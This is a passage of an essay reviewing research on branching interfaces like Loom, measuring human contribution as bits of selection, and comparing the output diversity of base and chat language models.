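Participants did most of their work in the chat. They opened the map to get an overview, find something again or compare alternatives, and some took to it much more than others. They had trouble telling which earlier messages a branch still contained, and found it difficult to combine the results of two branches. Combining branches is also difficult in Loom, because its merge command only joins a node to its parent or children, which lie on the same path. A writer who likes the start of one branch and an idea from another has to combine them by hand.

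*Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found in three online experiments, with 47, 44 and 40 participants, that whether a graph or a plain list of outputs works better depends on the question. Its program, GROVE, merges the words that many outputs share into one graph, so paths can separate and rejoin. In Loom, a node has only one parent, so two branches that arrive at the same sentence stay separate. Graph users were more accurate at judging which of two sets of outputs was more varied, while list readers did better at spotting specific differences between two sets and at understanding a single set. Participants said they would prefer to have both.

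For loom users, this suggests checking whether the model keeps producing the same idea across the tree, and reading sibling branches in full before choosing one.

### Branching on decisions

*Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026), from MIT and the University of Washington, describes a system that addresses the "said" and "replied" problem. The paper cites Loom as an earlier "multiverse", but the new system's branches come from decisions about a question instead of different samples from a model. If a user asks whether we should fear death, the system might first ask whether death is annihilation or a transition to something else. Each choice leads to further questions, and eventually to an answer. The user can go back and choose differently, or start from an answer and trace the assumptions behind it.

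The idea comes from statistics, where researchers sometimes run every reasonable version of an analysis to see whether their conclusion depends on arbitrary choices. In the conceptual version, one AI agent writes the tree of decisions, and a second checks it for faults, such as an option that commits the user to more than it states or a reasonable option that is missing. A third agent repairs the faults. All three run on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a chat model. The trees average 60 decisions and 140 answers for a philosophical question, and 464 decisions and 632 poems for a poetic theme.

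Ye and colleagues tested the system on 15 students, five in each of three fields. The philosophy students discussed a question with ChatGPT for up to 20 minutes, wrote a short essay, explored the tree for up to 20 more minutes and then revised the essay. All five made changes. One had argued that being identical differs from being indistinguishable, and reversed that answer. Another only added two open questions at the end.

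In the second group, computer science students decided how an AI assistant should respond to a contentious request, such as one for help cheating in an exam. They ranked four sample answers, then worked through the tree. Two changed their view of the ideal answer, and the other three added considerations or an offer of help. Three became more confident in their views and two became less confident, one of whom said that greater clarity had made them less sure.

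Every participant used the ordinary method first and the tree second, so they had already spent a while on the question when they revised. A second session with ChatGPT might also have led to changes. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the study is small and that they can't separate the effects of the generated decisions, the checks and the interface.

The poetry group's results also cast doubt on whether the decisions themselves were what helped. The students collected material for a poem, first with ChatGPT and then from the tree. None of the five felt they had learned anything about poetry from ChatGPT, but four learned something from the tree. One realized they disliked poems written in the second person after seeing them repeatedly. Ye and colleagues found that these benefits came from seeing many complete, specific poems, not from reading the decisions behind any one of them. An ordinary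 loom would also have supplied many poems, though perhaps less varied ones.

Some participants had trouble handling so much material. One poet felt cluttered and learned nothing from either method. A philosophy student worried about "abdicating my inquiry to the structure", though they thought the system very helpful overall. Another poet felt ideas were being pushed on them and asked why they would write a poem about an idea that wasn't theirs.

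The student poet who disliked the second person complained that the system accepts no instructions after the initial theme, whereas ChatGPT would drop the second person when told to. None of the system's poems came close to what the student wanted to write. In Loom, the student could have rewritten the second-person line and generated new continuations from there.

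## Choosing among outputs, and measuring how much the human contributed

Someone using Loom can write very little and still direct a text by choosing which completions to continue. Kees and janus want the human to do all the steering, but they have no test for whether that is happening. Measuring the information in the person's choices provides a partial test.

### Rejection sampling by hand

In the appendix to *Cyborgism*, janus describes a manual form of rejection sampling, the statistical method of drawing at random and discarding every draw that fails some test. Janus generates completions until one is good enough, continues from it, and branches again at a chosen point, usually within a paragraph. Getting a good enough completion takes fewer than five attempts on average in some situations and more than 100 in others.

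Janus had noticed that GPT-3's first completion was usually far worse than what a few retries would produce, so the method began partly as a way to get better prose. But a person can select for anything that differs between completions, including what happens in them. Suppose a character in a story opens a locked box, and in one completion out of eight the box holds a map. A writer who wants a map can keep sampling until one appears. The map is then part of the prompt, so the model will probably keep referring to it without more help. Choosing a completion in which the box holds an unpaid bill will instead lead to a story about debt.

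Janus typically adds half a sentence or a single word and otherwise steers the text by choosing among the model's outputs, often because the text is in a style that janus finds hard to write. Janus could control any feature of a text this way, but only a limited number at once. For example, janus steered a GPT-3 story towards a revelation about something like the interface janus wanted, but hadn't planned for the revelation to take the form of a manual for the "Loom of Time".

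The method depends on completions that differ from one another. Chat models' completions tend to vary less, which is one reason janus almost always uses base models.

### Bits of selection

Janus calls the person's contribution "bits of selection". A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. A choice among four carries two bits, and a choice among N carries log2 N, which is 2.3 bits for five completions and 6.6 for 100. These figures are maximums: if two of the five completions are gibberish that anyone would reject, the person is choosing among three, and the choice carries at most 1.6 bits.

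AI companies use a similar procedure called best-of-N, in which a program generates N outputs, scores each one and keeps the one with the highest score. Researchers usually measure its effect by how far it shifts the output away from what the model would have produced alone, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To calculate this, they take the logarithm of the factor by which selection has raised or lowered each text's probability, then average over the texts that selection produces.

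To work this out, imagine ranking everything the model might write from worst to best. Let u be the share of the model's output that ranks below a given text, so that a single random completion is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of N falls below u only if all N completions do, which has a probability of u^N. Selection therefore multiplies the probability of a text at position u by N·u^(N−1), and the average logarithm of that factor is

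∫₀¹ N·u^(N−1) · ln(N·u^(N−1)) du = ln N − (N−1)/N

The answer is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

| Completions per choice | Maximum information, log2 N (bits) | Best-of-N shift (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 5.2 |

The shift is smaller because the best of five completions isn't always in the top fifth of what the model could write. About a third of the time (0.8^5), all five come from the bottom four-fifths. Someone who always got a completion from the top fifth would shift the output by the full 2.3 bits.

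The gap also reflects how much other people can learn from the choice. Someone who sees all five completions and the person's pick can learn up to 2.3 bits about that person's taste. A reader who sees only the chosen completion doesn't know what the alternatives were, and can learn at most 1.2 bits on average.

Janus's own method differs slightly from best-of-N because janus stops at the first completion that is good enough. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives the shift in this case as the negative logarithm of the probability that a completion is acceptable. If one in five is acceptable, the person needs five draws on average and shifts the output by 2.3 bits, about twice the shift from always keeping the best of five, for the same average amount of reading. This holds only if the person's standard stays fixed, and a tired person may lower theirs after 30 bad completions.

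Many papers treated the best-of-N formula as exact until *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. In its example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most double the better output's probability, from a half to one, which is a shift of one bit, but the formula keeps growing with N. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same bound differently.

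The formula is close to exact when each output is improbable, so that the same one rarely turns up twice. This holds for whole paragraphs from a base model, but it can fail for single words. In the earlier example "So long and thanks for", the model gave "all" a probability of 0.44, so a person selecting for that word can contribute at most 1.2 bits.

### A hundred choices

Because the shift grows only with the logarithm of N, selecting among whole documents soon becomes impractical. OpenAI calculates that a shift of 10 nats, about 14 bits, would require picking the best of around 60,000 samples. But a Loom user who keeps the best of five paragraphs adds 0.8 nats each time, and so passes 10 nats after thirteen rounds, or 65 generated paragraphs. Beirami and colleagues say that selecting block by block generally gives a similar trade-off between quality and shift with a tenth as many samples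 per choice. However, the best paragraph at one step may lead to a dead end three paragraphs later, and the user then has to go back up the tree.

Suppose a person writes a text by making 100 choices, each among five paragraphs. The choices carry at most 232 bits, or 117 if the person always keeps the best of five by a fixed ranking. In 1951, Shannon used his guessing game to estimate that printed English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. The rate is this low because readers can predict most letters from the ones before. At those rates, 232 bits is the information in 180 to 390 typed characters, or roughly 30 to 65 words.

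Estimates based on whole words are less certain. The forum post *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction* discusses a claim that humans have a perplexity of 12, meaning they are as unsure of the next word as if they were choosing among 12 equally likely ones. At the equivalent 3.6 bits a word, the hundred choices would be worth about 65 words, but the post calls the method behind the claim dubious.

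On either estimate, the choices contain no more information than a short typed paragraph. If each generated paragraph is 80 words long, the finished text has 8,000 words, and the person has read 40,000 words to produce it.

Still, 232 bits of choices can shape a story considerably. Steering it into a plot turn that the model would take one time in 100 takes 6.6 bits, so the choices could be enough for 35 such turns. Most of the remaining information in the text concerns matters the person may not care about, such as which of two synonyms a sentence uses. The same arithmetic helps explain why janus could control only so much at once. A choice among five paragraphs provides about two bits, enough to select for one feature that appears in a quarter of completions, but not for three such features together.

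Typing is often a more efficient way to steer the model than choosing among its outputs. If a person types a word the model gave a one in 1,000 chance, that word contributes about 10 bits, more than choosing one of five paragraphs four times. Someone who already knows that the box should hold a map is better off writing "map". Choosing makes more sense when the person would recognise a good paragraph but couldn't have written it.

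### Authorship by selection

Gwern used the same kind of accounting for a picture in *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop* (2025). He had made the picture, a staring eye in a jar, with the image generator Midjourney. He estimated the most information that each step could have contributed:

| Step | Bits, at most |
|---|---|
| About 9,000 earlier ratings that fitted Midjourney to his taste | 13 |
| Choosing a reference style | 9 |
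| A text prompt of about eight words | 20 |
| Five to ten rounds of picking one image out of four | 20 |
| Redrawing about a ninth of the picture | 2.1 |
| Choosing how to enlarge it | 1 |

The total is about 65 bits. Gwern estimates that a typical blog illustration, the first result from a prompt of one to three words, takes under 10 bits. His picture therefore contained about six times as much information, but he guesses that it took closer to 100 times the effort. He used many of his choices to reject malformed images that a better model wouldn't have produced. He thinks that with a perfect model, he could reach the exact picture he wanted in fewer than 30 rounds of choosing among four images.

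These are rough upper limits, as Gwern says, and the one for selection is probably too high. By the best-of-N formula, keeping the best of four shifts the result by 0.9 bits, so ten rounds would contribute about nine bits instead of 20. Gwern also predicts that people will like a picture more when its maker has put more bits into it. This is a guess until it is tested, which he suggests doing by showing people versions from different stages of the work.

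In *The Dearth of the Author in AI-Supported Writing*, Kreminski (2024) argues that writing 1,500 words used to take at least about 1,500 decisions. Now a person can type one sentence and get a text of that length, with the tool making nearly all the decisions. Kreminski argues that because a tool makes similar decisions for everyone, its users' texts come to resemble one another and the users feel little ownership of them. Kreminski hopes for tools that lead writers to make more decisions per word than they otherwise could, which would produce an "abundance of the author".

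Loom could be used either way. In the example above, the person made one choice for every 80 words, far fewer than an ordinary writer makes. A 20-word instruction to a chatbot carries roughly 70 to 160 bits by Shannon's figures, so 100 careful choices carry at most about as much information as three such instructions. A person who branches at every sentence and rewrites as they go would score much better on Kreminski's measure.

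People can't tell from a finished work how many choices went into it. *Endless Forms Most Similar* (Kreminski, 2025) illustrates this by showing a finished picture beside its many discarded versions. Kreminski thinks this hidden selection explains why people call AI art soulless and why artists who throw away dozens of outputs are baffled by the charge. A Loom tree preserves the discarded versions, but readers see them only if the author publishes the tree.

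*Language Ex Machina* is a long essay about language and machines that Janus wrote almost entirely by selection. The prompt, given to the OpenAI base model code-davinci-002, was one heading and the symbol that opens a block quotation. Janus then chose among the model's completions in Loom and made occasional small edits. Janus was looking for certain ideas, some of which later appeared in "Simulators", and describes everything in the essay as "admitted intentionally with something like a destination in mind".

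That is a reasonable claim to authorship, but it covers only the interesting ideas janus was selecting for. This selection did not remove factual errors. Janus warns that some of the essay's statements are untrue and most of its links lead nowhere. One of its epigraphs credits the mathematician Georg Cantor with a version of a famous line by the philosopher Hegel.

### What a selected output proves about the model

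When GPT-3 was new, people widely shared its most impressive outputs, and others questioned what these proved. The forum post *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* warned that users were fooling themselves. They could undo and retry until they got a good reply, then cut whatever spoiled it. They were also more likely to share interesting transcripts than dull ones, and readers passed on the best of those. Even transcripts from people who never retried would therefore make the model look better than it was.

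Selection can also hide a model's difficulty in staying coherent over a long text. One blogger published an interview with GPT-3's imitation of a well-known AI researcher, having often generated several replies and kept the best. A reader who hadn't known this felt misled, because the interview had seemed to show that GPT-3 could stay coherent at length, when the blogger had supplied much of the coherence by choosing the replies.

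In reply to the warning about selection, Gwern argued that bad prompts and settings mislead people far more. Picking the best outputs might raise the share of good ones from one in 100 to all of them, a change of 6.6 bits, but a bad prompt could lower it from nearly all to one in a billion, a change of 30 bits. For example, a model that gets a question wrong at a temperature of zero will get it wrong every time, even if sampling at a higher temperature and ranking the results would nearly always give the right answer. Gwern added that critics like sharing bad outputs even more than enthusiasts like sharing good ones.

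His numbers are illustrative, not measured, and they don't address the complaint about the interview. Although a bad prompt makes people underestimate what a model can do at its best, they overestimate what it will do in their own use when they judge it by a selected output.

A success picked from several outputs is weaker evidence of a model's ability the more easily luck could have produced it. If someone asks a yes-or-no question and retries until the answer is right, the success proves nothing, because one bit of selection can supply the whole answer. A sum with a three-digit answer is harder to get by luck, but 100 random guesses would still have about a one-in-ten chance of including the right number. No one could find a coherent 80-word paragraph in 100 random strings of letters, so the model must have produced the coherence within that paragraph. But if a person chose each of a hundred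 paragraphs in turn, those choices could have supplied much of the coherence between them.

In the discussion of the interview, a commenter proposed a way to measure selection in bits. At each step, the person divides the model's possible continuations into two halves of equal probability. Choosing a half counts as one bit. Flipping a coin instead adds no bits, because the model's own probabilities then decide what comes next. The person can also generate three paragraphs and either pick one or go back a step, which counts as two bits because there are four options. Going back counts as an option so that retries add to the total. The total limits how far selection could have moved the text from what the model would have written alone, so a reader could compare an interview that used 10 bits of selection with one that used 200.

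Participants in the discussion of selection bias suggested simpler habits. One participant already recorded rerolls, described the range of outputs around any impressive one, and included some failures. They doubted this would be enough, because reading that only 30% of completions were correct doesn't feel the same as reading the other 70%. Someone else suggested trying several wordings of each prompt, which would also help with Gwern's objection. Another proposal was for interfaces to save rejected alternatives, as Loom does.

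### What the count leaves out

The figure of 232 bits counts only the choices among paragraphs. A Loom user also decides where to branch. Cutting an 80-word completion after one of its words is a choice among 80 options and carries up to 6.3 bits, more than choosing among five completions. Edits also contribute, but measuring them requires the probabilities that the model assigned to the new words. Counting branch points and edits could therefore give a much larger human contribution than 232 bits.

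Bits also don't measure time or importance. At 240 words a minute, reading the 40,000 words in the example would take nearly three hours, while typing 65 words takes about two minutes. And choosing between "said" and "replied" can carry as much information as deciding whether a character dies.

The largest omission from the bit count is the quality of the person's judgement. Someone who always picks the most flattering paragraph contributes as many bits as someone who always picks the truest. *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (2026) stresses that best-of-N works only as well as the scores used to rank the outputs. OpenAI's post explains that when the score is imperfect, selecting harder for it makes the results worse past a certain point, judged by the standard people care about. In OpenAI's experiments with reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarising, this typically happened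 after a shift of around 10 nats.

Those results concern scores from trained models, but a person's sense of what sounds right is also an imperfect score. A researcher who reads 100 objections to an alignment method and keeps the most convincing one is more likely to find a real flaw than one who reads five, but also more likely to be fooled by a convincing mistake.

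## How base models and chat models compare for ideas and writing

Cyborgists prefer base models because they believe post-training narrows the range of what a model writes, leaving people less to choose from. Experiments on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, confirm this narrowing. They give weaker support to the claim that people do better work with base models, and researchers have rarely had the same people use both base and chat models. Base models also produce far more unusable text than chat models.

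### How post-training concentrates probability

RLHF rewards a model for texts that human raters are likely to prefer. A model that always wrote the highest-scoring text would collect the most reward, so the reward gives no reason to keep a second-best answer available. Developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the tuned model moves away from the base model, usually measured by KL divergence. In theory, training then gives each text x the probability

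p(x) = p₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where p₀(x) is the base model's probability, r(x) is the reward, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a base model is equally likely to compare time to a river or to a thief, and raters score the river 0.2 points higher. If β is 0.05, the river becomes e⁴, or about 55, times as likely as the thief. Because of this small difference in score, a user would need about 56 completions on average to see the thief once.

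Raising the temperature does little to undo this. If one word has a probability of 99% and another has 1%, doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 still leaves the first at 91%. In a real vocabulary, it also makes thousands of nonsensical tokens more likely. A high enough temperature does change the text, but much of the change is for the worse. Gwern, in *Generative AI mode collapse*, calls the setting useless on such models, which is slightly too strong.

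*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026) measures the narrowing with a "branching factor", roughly the number of plausible next tokens. Post-training sharply reduces this number at the start of an output, where a base model has the most options. The number also falls as a text gets longer, in both base and chat models, because each sentence limits what can sensibly follow. This suggests that a Loom user's branches will differ most when they start near the beginning.

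Users were calling the loss of variety "mode collapse" by 2022, when janus wrote a post called "Mysteries of Mode Collapse". Gwern's *‘AI mode collapse’ directory* now includes the post among many other entries. The symptoms he lists include a refusal to write unrhymed poetry and an inability to produce random numbers. He thinks companies tolerated the problem because post-training visibly improves the default answer, while people notice the lost variety only when they compare many outputs.

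### Tests of randomness and variety

West and Potts (2025) tested the random-number complaint in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*. They compared Meta's Llama-3.1 base models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters to four chat versions built from each. They asked every model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 valid answers. The base models' answers were somewhat uneven, but the chat versions' answers were at least roughly ten times further from an even spread. Meta's own chat version answered 7 most of the time. The base models also gave 7 more often than any other number, so post-training seems to have exaggerated an existing bias.

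When asked for ten numbers in a row, the chat models spread their choices more evenly but avoided repeats. A truly random list of this kind most often contains three repeats, as did the base models' lists, while the chat models' lists most often contained none.

West and Potts then had the models play games against a program that had access to their probabilities and always countered their most likely move. In 500 games of rock paper scissors, the larger base model lost 15 percentage points more rounds than it won. The deficit for its chat versions was between 21 and 50 points. In a hiding game where a perfectly random player would escape about 85% of the time, the larger base model escaped 75.5% of the time and the chat versions 31% to 53%.

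Tests of ideas matter more to writers than tests of random numbers, because writers can get random numbers elsewhere. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) count two answers as distinct only if a user who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other, so the same plot with new names doesn't count. They labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. The classifier matched their labels on 79% of the remaining pairs, so its counts are approximate.

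Researchers drew ten answers to each of 1,100 prompts from 20 chat models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave an average of 1.76 distinct answers per prompt, and GPT-4o gave 2.88. The researchers also answered 100 of the prompts themselves, and their eight answers per prompt were more varied than those of most of the models. Within a model family, larger models tended to give less varied answers than smaller ones.

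Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, used the same classifier to compare a base model directly with its chat version. They took open-ended requests from real conversations with ChatGPT and drew ten outputs per request:

| Model | Distinct outputs out of 10 | Mean quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (base) | 8.13 | 1.28 |
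| Llama-3-8B-Instruct (chat) | 2.58 | 7.62 |

The quality scores come from a reward model, a network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. Wang and colleagues followed the procedure of NoveltyBench, which scores quality from 1 to 10, so the base model's average is close to the minimum.

### Sameness across different models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Hivemind* that asking several chat models the same question adds less variety than one might expect. They put 100 open-ended questions to more than 70 models, 50 times each, and compared the answers using embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers. For 79% of combinations of model and question, the model's answers to that question had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 would mean identical. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of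 the Chinese model Qwen wrote the same social media motto word for word.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same question will look similar by this measure, whatever ideas they contain. They found that 20% to 32% of pairs with clearly different ideas score above 0.8. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* did so two to three times as often, so this effect doesn't explain all of the similarity. However, Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers to the same questions, so we can't tell whether the models are more repetitive than people.

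The two research teams also disagree about how to describe the repetition. Jiang and colleagues asked models for metaphors about time and found two main clusters of answers, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the test on 15 newer models and found that 80.5% of the answers mentioned a river, while the rest included pickpockets, glaciers, calligraphers and many others. Of the 12 topics they tried, time produced some of the least varied answers.

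This matters to people who sample many outputs and choose among them, because more sampling can turn up metaphors that are rare but not ones that have vanished. Much of the variety came from five models that often gave several metaphors in one reply. Among the answers that gave only one, 85.1% used the river.

### Variety among outputs worth keeping

A count of distinct outputs does not measure quality, so ten random strings of letters would score ten out of ten. In NoveltyBench, the smallest model, a Llama with one billion parameters, gave the most varied answers, but several models with fewer distinct answers scored higher once Zhang and colleagues took quality into account.

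*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) centres its case against base models on a proposed measure of diversity, which divides the number of distinct outputs that pass a quality test by the total number of outputs. A base model that gives ten different story ideas, only one of which makes sense, scores 0.1, while a chat model that repeats three sensible ideas across ten outputs scores 0.3.

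The tests used 108 open-ended programming tasks, with 32 programs from each model for each task. A program passed if it ran without errors and returned something on every test input, and two programs counted as the same if their results always matched. The tests also included 100 story prompts, for which GPT-4.1 mini, a chat model, judged quality and similarity.

Base models produced more varied output than preference-trained models when Shypula and colleagues ignored quality and compared embeddings of programs or the judge's similarity ratings of stories. When they included quality, the preference-trained models were ahead by about 1.3 standard deviations for programs and 1.5 for stories, both large gaps. Among working programs alone, the preference-trained models repeated themselves more than models with only instruction tuning, but they came out ahead overall because many more of their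 programs worked.

The story result depends on a chat model's judgment, which there is some reason to distrust. In a small test, West and Potts compared poems from the larger Llama base model and two of its chat versions. Each model supplied five four-line poems on each of four topics. Paid annotators made 720 comparisons between pairs of poems, choosing the more original one, the more pleasant one or simply the one they preferred.

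The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics, which would happen about one time in 81 if the three models were equally original. It never wrote the most pleasant poem, and it wrote the most preferred one only once. Its winning poem about coffee opens "Adenosine wrapped in caffeine", while a chat version's poem begins "Rich aroma fills the air". Across all the poems, preference rose with pleasantness but had almost no relation to originality. A judge trained on people's preferences may therefore undervalue originality, which is what a base model does best.

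This objection doesn't apply to the programs, since a program either runs or it doesn't. For a cyborg, the number of outputs the person is willing to read matters more there. Suppose one in ten of a base model's completions is usable and the usable ones all differ, while a chat model's completions are all usable but contain only three ideas. After 10 completions, the chat model leads by three ideas to one. They are tied after 30, and after 100 the base model leads by ten to three.

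These numbers are invented, and they understate the chat model's range, since it would probably produce a fourth idea in 100 tries. But they show why a test that stops at ten or 32 outputs may not answer the question for someone like janus, who sometimes samples more than 100 times.

Zhang and colleagues build a version of this trade-off into their benchmark. They assume that after each answer a user has an 80% chance of asking for another, so the tenth answer counts 13% as much as the first, and a repeated answer counts for nothing. When they assumed more patient users, the larger chat models lost their lead over smaller ones that gave more varied answers. Loom users are among the most patient, but they still have to spend time on the outputs they reject.

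### Base models under assistant-style prompts

Base models also converge when the prompt reads like a chat model's reply. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B, a base model, the opening "Here is a metaphor about time: time is" and got a wide range of continuations, including a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same words, 87% of the completions compared time to a river. With the same added text, two other base models, OLMo 3 and Qwen3, compared time to a thief in 85% and 76% of completions.

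Giving the model three well-known metaphors as examples had a similar effect. Less common examples moderately reduced the convergence, and examples about nature shifted the answers towards nature. Showing a base model a few clichés to explain the task is therefore likely to produce more clichés. Qwen3 needed less prompting than the others to converge, possibly because its pretraining text contained more assistant-like writing.

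Fortier and colleagues conclude that post-training mostly reveals preferences that a model already has. The chat models they tested already gave very similar answers after instruction tuning, the first stage of post-training, and the later stages added little to that similarity. To try to change the preferred metaphor for time, they trained the Llama base model on about 1,000 examples, one of which compared time to a sandwich. When they then asked for metaphors about time, none of the answers mentioned a sandwich, and 48% still mentioned a river. The model adopted the sandwich metaphor only when they repeated that example five to seven times. A single extra example of a metaphor the model already favoured made that metaphor much more common.

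The experiments cover five topics and one simple form of writing, and the base models were all small, but the results still complicate the cyborgists' claim. Post-training may mostly restrict the model to a kind of document in which the usual answers are most likely, rather than remove the unusual ones. If so, the advantage of a base model is that the user can choose a different kind of document, and a user who writes chat-style prompts loses much of that advantage.

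### Ways to restore variety

If a chat model can still produce the unusual answers, a better prompt should bring out some of them. Zhang and colleagues tried rewording the request each time, telling the model in advance to give novel answers, and asking for a different answer with the earlier ones still in the conversation. The last method can work well because the model can see its previous answers and avoid them. Sibling branches in Loom are generated without seeing each other, so they can repeat the same ideas.

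In verbalized sampling, described in a 2025 paper, the user asks the model for several answers at once, with a probability for each. The user can then pick any of them, including those the model rated as unlikely.

Prompting for variety only partly solves the problem, though. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, a November 2026 paper, tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on writing teaching materials such as maths problems and feedback on essays. Prompts that called for variety cut the overlap in wording between outputs by 34% and the similarity in meaning by 28%, but the outputs were still 66% more alike in wording and 27% more alike in meaning than human teaching materials. The vocabulary changed more than the substance, and the models still relied on much the same types of feedback and problem.

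Wang and colleagues take a different approach and have a base model and its chat version write a text together. Before each word, a simple program called a router decides which of them will supply it. The best router follows two rules:

1. If the chat model's most likely next token is punctuation or formatting, the chat model writes it.
2. Otherwise, the router looks at the base model's most likely next token. If its probability is below a set threshold, the base model writes the next word. If not, the chat model does.

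Suppose a user asks for a place to visit in the summer and the text so far is "You could go to". Many places could come next, so the base model's top choice might have a probability of only 5%, and the base model picks the destination. A few words later the sentence may need a comma. The base model gives the comma a very high probability, so the chat model writes it. Raising the probability threshold for switching to the chat model gives the base model more of the words and makes the outputs more varied. In practice the base model contributes less as the text goes on.

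Wang and colleagues report that their method jointly improves diversity and quality by 21.3% over the strongest alternatives that need no further training. Their detailed results use a different measure, the area under a curve of quality against diversity. Averaged over 22 pairings of diversity and quality measures, the method scored 0.403, compared with 0.261 for the next-best method and 0.186 for the chat model at a range of temperatures. Pairing two chat models instead brought almost no benefit, which suggests that the base model provided the useful variety.

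Four expert annotators also compared the mixed outputs with the chat model's. On NoveltyBench prompts, they rated the quality of the mixed outputs 4.04 out of 5 and the chat model's 2.83, although the automatic quality scores were almost equal. They judged the mixed outputs more creative for 80% of those prompts and for 62% of the prompts from real ChatGPT conversations. The annotators had only fair agreement on which set was more diverse.

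This is some of the best evidence that base models have something valuable to offer, and it also supports the suspicion that automatic scores undervalue it. But the text was steered by a router, not a person. The router automated what a cyborg would do by hand, using the base model freely where many continuations are possible and restricting it elsewhere. High thresholds also make the text more likely to stop too early.

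### Experiments with writers

A writer can reject or rewrite a model's dull suggestions, so results from models alone don't show what happens when people use them. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) ran the experiment closest to the cyborgists' way of working. They hired 38 experienced writers to write 300 short argumentative essays on ten topics, such as the most important things students learn at school. In each of 100 sessions, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with the base model GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned with human feedback.

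When writers pressed the Tab key, they saw five possible continuations of their text. They could accept one and edit it, or ignore them all, but they had to ask for suggestions at least five times per essay. The interface resembled a simple loom without the tree, and both models worked by continuing the writer's text.

| | Alone | With GPT-3 | With InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of essays on the same topic | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
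| Share of key points that were unique | 94.1% | 92.7% | 87.7% |
| Share of five-word phrases that were unique | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |
| Share of the text from the model | – | 35.6% | 32.5% |

Padmakumar and He used another language model to summarise each essay as a list of key points, then compared the lists to score how similar the essays were. Essays written with InstructGPT were significantly more alike than those written with GPT-3 or without a model, while the GPT-3 essays did not differ significantly from those that people wrote alone. The InstructGPT essays also had the smallest share of unique points. The exact share depends on how strictly one groups similar points together, but the ranking held at every setting they tried. Writers accepted about 70% of suggestions from either model, so low uptake of one model's suggestions doesn't explain the gap. The loss of variety came from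 the text that InstructGPT supplied, as the sentences that people wrote themselves were no less varied.

The differences are small, and essays written with GPT-3 scored slightly worse than those written without a model on every measure of variety in the table. The experiment therefore suggests that a tuned model makes a group's writing more alike and that a base model mostly avoids this effect. It gives no evidence that a base model makes writers more original than they would be alone. The measures describe variety across the group, which may not matter to a single author who wants one good essay, and they don't assess the quality of the essays.

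Most later experiments have varied something other than the type of model. *Beyond chat* (Ocampo, Bown and Grace, 2025) tested whether people contribute more when they can edit the text directly. At a museum event in Sydney, 23 visitors wrote very short science fiction stories with GPT-3.5. Twelve had only a chat window, while the other 11 also had an editor where both they and the model could change the story.

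Participants who had only the chat window more often said that the AI had done most of the work. One compared the process to "giving the recipe of a cake to someone and letting it do it" and felt no real satisfaction. Those with the editor were more likely to say that the story contained their own words. With so few participants, none of the rating differences was statistically significant.

In a second study, 25 people used an improved version with GPT-4o, and 20 of them described the experience as highly enjoyable. Several wanted the program to show which words the AI had changed. This study had no comparison group, although some participants said they had more control than in ChatGPT. Both studies support the cyborgists' views about close steering, but they used only chat models, so they don't test the cyborgists' preference for base models. Writers may be able to get much of the benefit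 of working in the text without a base model.

Three experiments from 2026 also concern how people and AI divide the work. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* places a person at different stages of a writing process that AI otherwise carries out. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* compares people who write with no AI, with one general assistant and with two specialised ones. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* compares essays by students, by AI and by the two together, under three kinds of prompt. Of all these studies with people, only Padmakumar and He's had them write with both a base model and a tuned one, and both models are now several generations old.

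### Frontier models and research ideas

Researchers have tested for sameness in the output of recent frontier chat models, including GPT-5.2 in the study of teaching materials and the 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI that Schaeffer and colleagues used. Neither study compared these models with their own base versions, which the companies don't offer to the public. Direct comparisons between base and chat versions have used much smaller or older models, mainly Llama versions with 8 billion to 70 billion parameters, so the gap in variety could be larger or smaller in frontier models.

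The gap in competence probably matters more there. A researcher who wants a base model today usually has to use one weaker than the best chat model, losing knowledge and reasoning as well as polish. None of the experiments above made the fair comparison for that researcher, which is between the strongest available base model and a frontier chat model prompted for variety.

None of these studies measured research ideas. Their tasks were metaphors, poems, stories, short programs, school essays and everyday requests, where an unusual answer is often welcome and a reader can judge it in seconds. An expert may need an hour to assess an unusual idea for an alignment experiment, so each bad completion wastes far more time. But a researcher may need only one good idea out of hundreds, and averages over ten outputs are a poor guide to the best one in 500. A test of which kind of model helps more would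 give researchers equal time with each and have experts rate their best ideas without knowing which model had helped.

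## The case for cyborgism as a way to speed up alignment research

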